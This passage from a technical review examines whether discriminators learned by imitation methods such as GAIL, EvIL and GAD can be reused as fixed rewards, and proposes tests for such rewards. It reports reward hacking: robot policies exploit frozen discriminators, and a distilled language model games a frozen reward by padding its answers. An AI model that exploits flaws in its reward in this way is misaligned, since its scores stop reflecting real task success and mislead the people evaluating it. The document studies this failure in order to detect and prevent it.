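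The same paper compared final rewards in a small room where the goal was to visit every place equally often. An agent that starts in one corner needs more reward for distant places, and *f-IRL*'s reward had this pattern, while the reward derived from GAIL's discriminator did not.

*f-IRL* also repeated the disabled-robot test and scored 141. Its figures for AIRL and the true reward are identical to those of Fu and colleagues, so it probably copied them. Its GAIL figure matches their maze result instead of their robot result. The small lead over AIRL is therefore weak evidence that *f-IRL* performs better.

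*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy et al., 2024) tested a GAIL-style reward more directly by training new agents from scratch in the same environment, with the final discriminator as the reward. On Ant, the new agents had negative returns, and on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid they stopped improving well below the expert. The discriminator had been trained on 100 expert trajectories with a gradient penalty, so these failures are unlikely to be due to too few demonstrations or a lack of smoothing.

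Their remedy exposes the discriminator to more kinds of bad behaviour. It keeps data from all past policies, averages five discriminators trained alongside five agents, and occasionally restarts an agent from scratch. The table shows how closely the final reward correlated with the true reward on states the agents visited.

| Changes to the original method | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
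| None | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Data from all past policies | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Random restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Random restarts helped more than any other single change to training, as the two-state example suggests, because a restarted agent revisits the states a new agent will encounter. Correlation with the true reward is an imperfect measure, since a heavily shaped reward can correlate poorly with the true one and still train a good policy. But new agents also performed much better with the full method.

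Sapora and colleagues then searched for a shaping term that makes retraining faster. They tested 64 candidates in each of 300 generations, or 19,200 partial training runs, so the method needs a simulator that uses little compute. With this term, new agents matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. The agents also outperformed cloned policies when the environment replaced 5% of actions with random ones, and when the robots' limbs had different lengths.

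### Restricting the new agent or avoiding negative examples

A frozen discriminator can work as a reward when the new policy has little freedom to exploit it. *ASE* (2022) trains a simulated humanoid to perform a range of skills, then freezes the discriminator. For each new task, a second policy learns only which skill to use, with a reward that combines task success and the frozen discriminator's score. The paper reports that policies often exploit fixed discriminators, but that the trained skills largely prevented this. A policy that controls every joint directly would not have this protection.

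*SMP* trains a diffusion model on motion recordings, without negative examples. It then freezes the model and rewards movements when the model accurately predicts the noise added to them. The reward therefore doesn't depend on any earlier agent's mistakes. Mu and colleagues report motion quality comparable to the best adversarial methods. They argue that adding noise makes the model's guidance more reliable far from the recordings, although the model must still extrapolate there.

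### A frozen discriminator for language models

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, directly compared a frozen discriminator with one that continued to learn. Their method, GAD, trains a student model to imitate about 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat. The discriminator gives each complete answer a score, and its loss is

−log sigmoid(score of teacher's answer − score of student's answer)

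For the frozen version, they first trained a student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. They then trained the discriminator for two passes against that student's answers and used it as a fixed reward. After about 300 training steps, the student had begun to exploit this reward by writing far too much, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments) against a limit of 1,536. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

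Ye and colleagues do not explain why long answers earned high scores. Perhaps the teacher's answers were somewhat longer than the first student's, and the discriminator extrapolated that difference. The student receives one score per answer instead of a reward at every step, so the cause is not the bonus for long episodes that GAIL agents can exploit.

The frozen discriminator in this comparison had learned from only one version of the student, whereas the other discriminator kept learning from new versions. A fairer test of reuse would freeze the discriminator at the end of successful GAD training and use it as the fixed reward for a new student. For the main benchmark results, Ye and colleagues chose among saved models partly by whether their answers were an acceptable length, so those scores are weak evidence that length never became a problem.

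Ma and colleagues later improved GAD by drawing half of each discriminator batch from a pool of recent comparisons, which covered about 16 training steps. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points across two student models and three automated judges. They did not test a frozen discriminator.

As in control tasks, the language-model agent found high scores outside the data used to train its discriminator. But a student model starts out fluent and close to its teacher, whereas a new robot policy often starts with random movements. The student's answers also don't change the physical situation it faces next. These differences give a new robot policy more opportunity to reach unfamiliar states, so the 300 steps are not a guide to how soon it would fail.

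### How to test a reusable reward

A test should freeze the reward and train several new policies on it from different random starting weights, because McKinney and colleagues found that the same procedure could produce both good and very poor agents. At least one policy should use a different learning algorithm, and some should train for longer than the original agent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that new agents did well on its corrected rewards, but that performance on a simulated glucose-monitoring task got worse with much longer training. Evaluators should measure success with the true task reward or human judges, since scores from the frozen reward don't show where that reward is wrong.

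The new policies should also start in states away from the demonstrated path, such as halfway through a stumble. Training a second group on the true reward from the same states would show whether recovery is possible. If only the second group recovers, the learned reward is probably the cause.

Finally, the same expert should provide fresh demonstrations, including some from the new starting states. Their scores show the held-out gap and any good recoveries that the reward wrongly penalises. They also help detect exploitation, because an agent that scores far above the expert it is supposed to imitate has probably found an error in the reward. In the two-state example, a fresh demonstration would score 13.9 under the frozen reward and the new agent would score 31.3.
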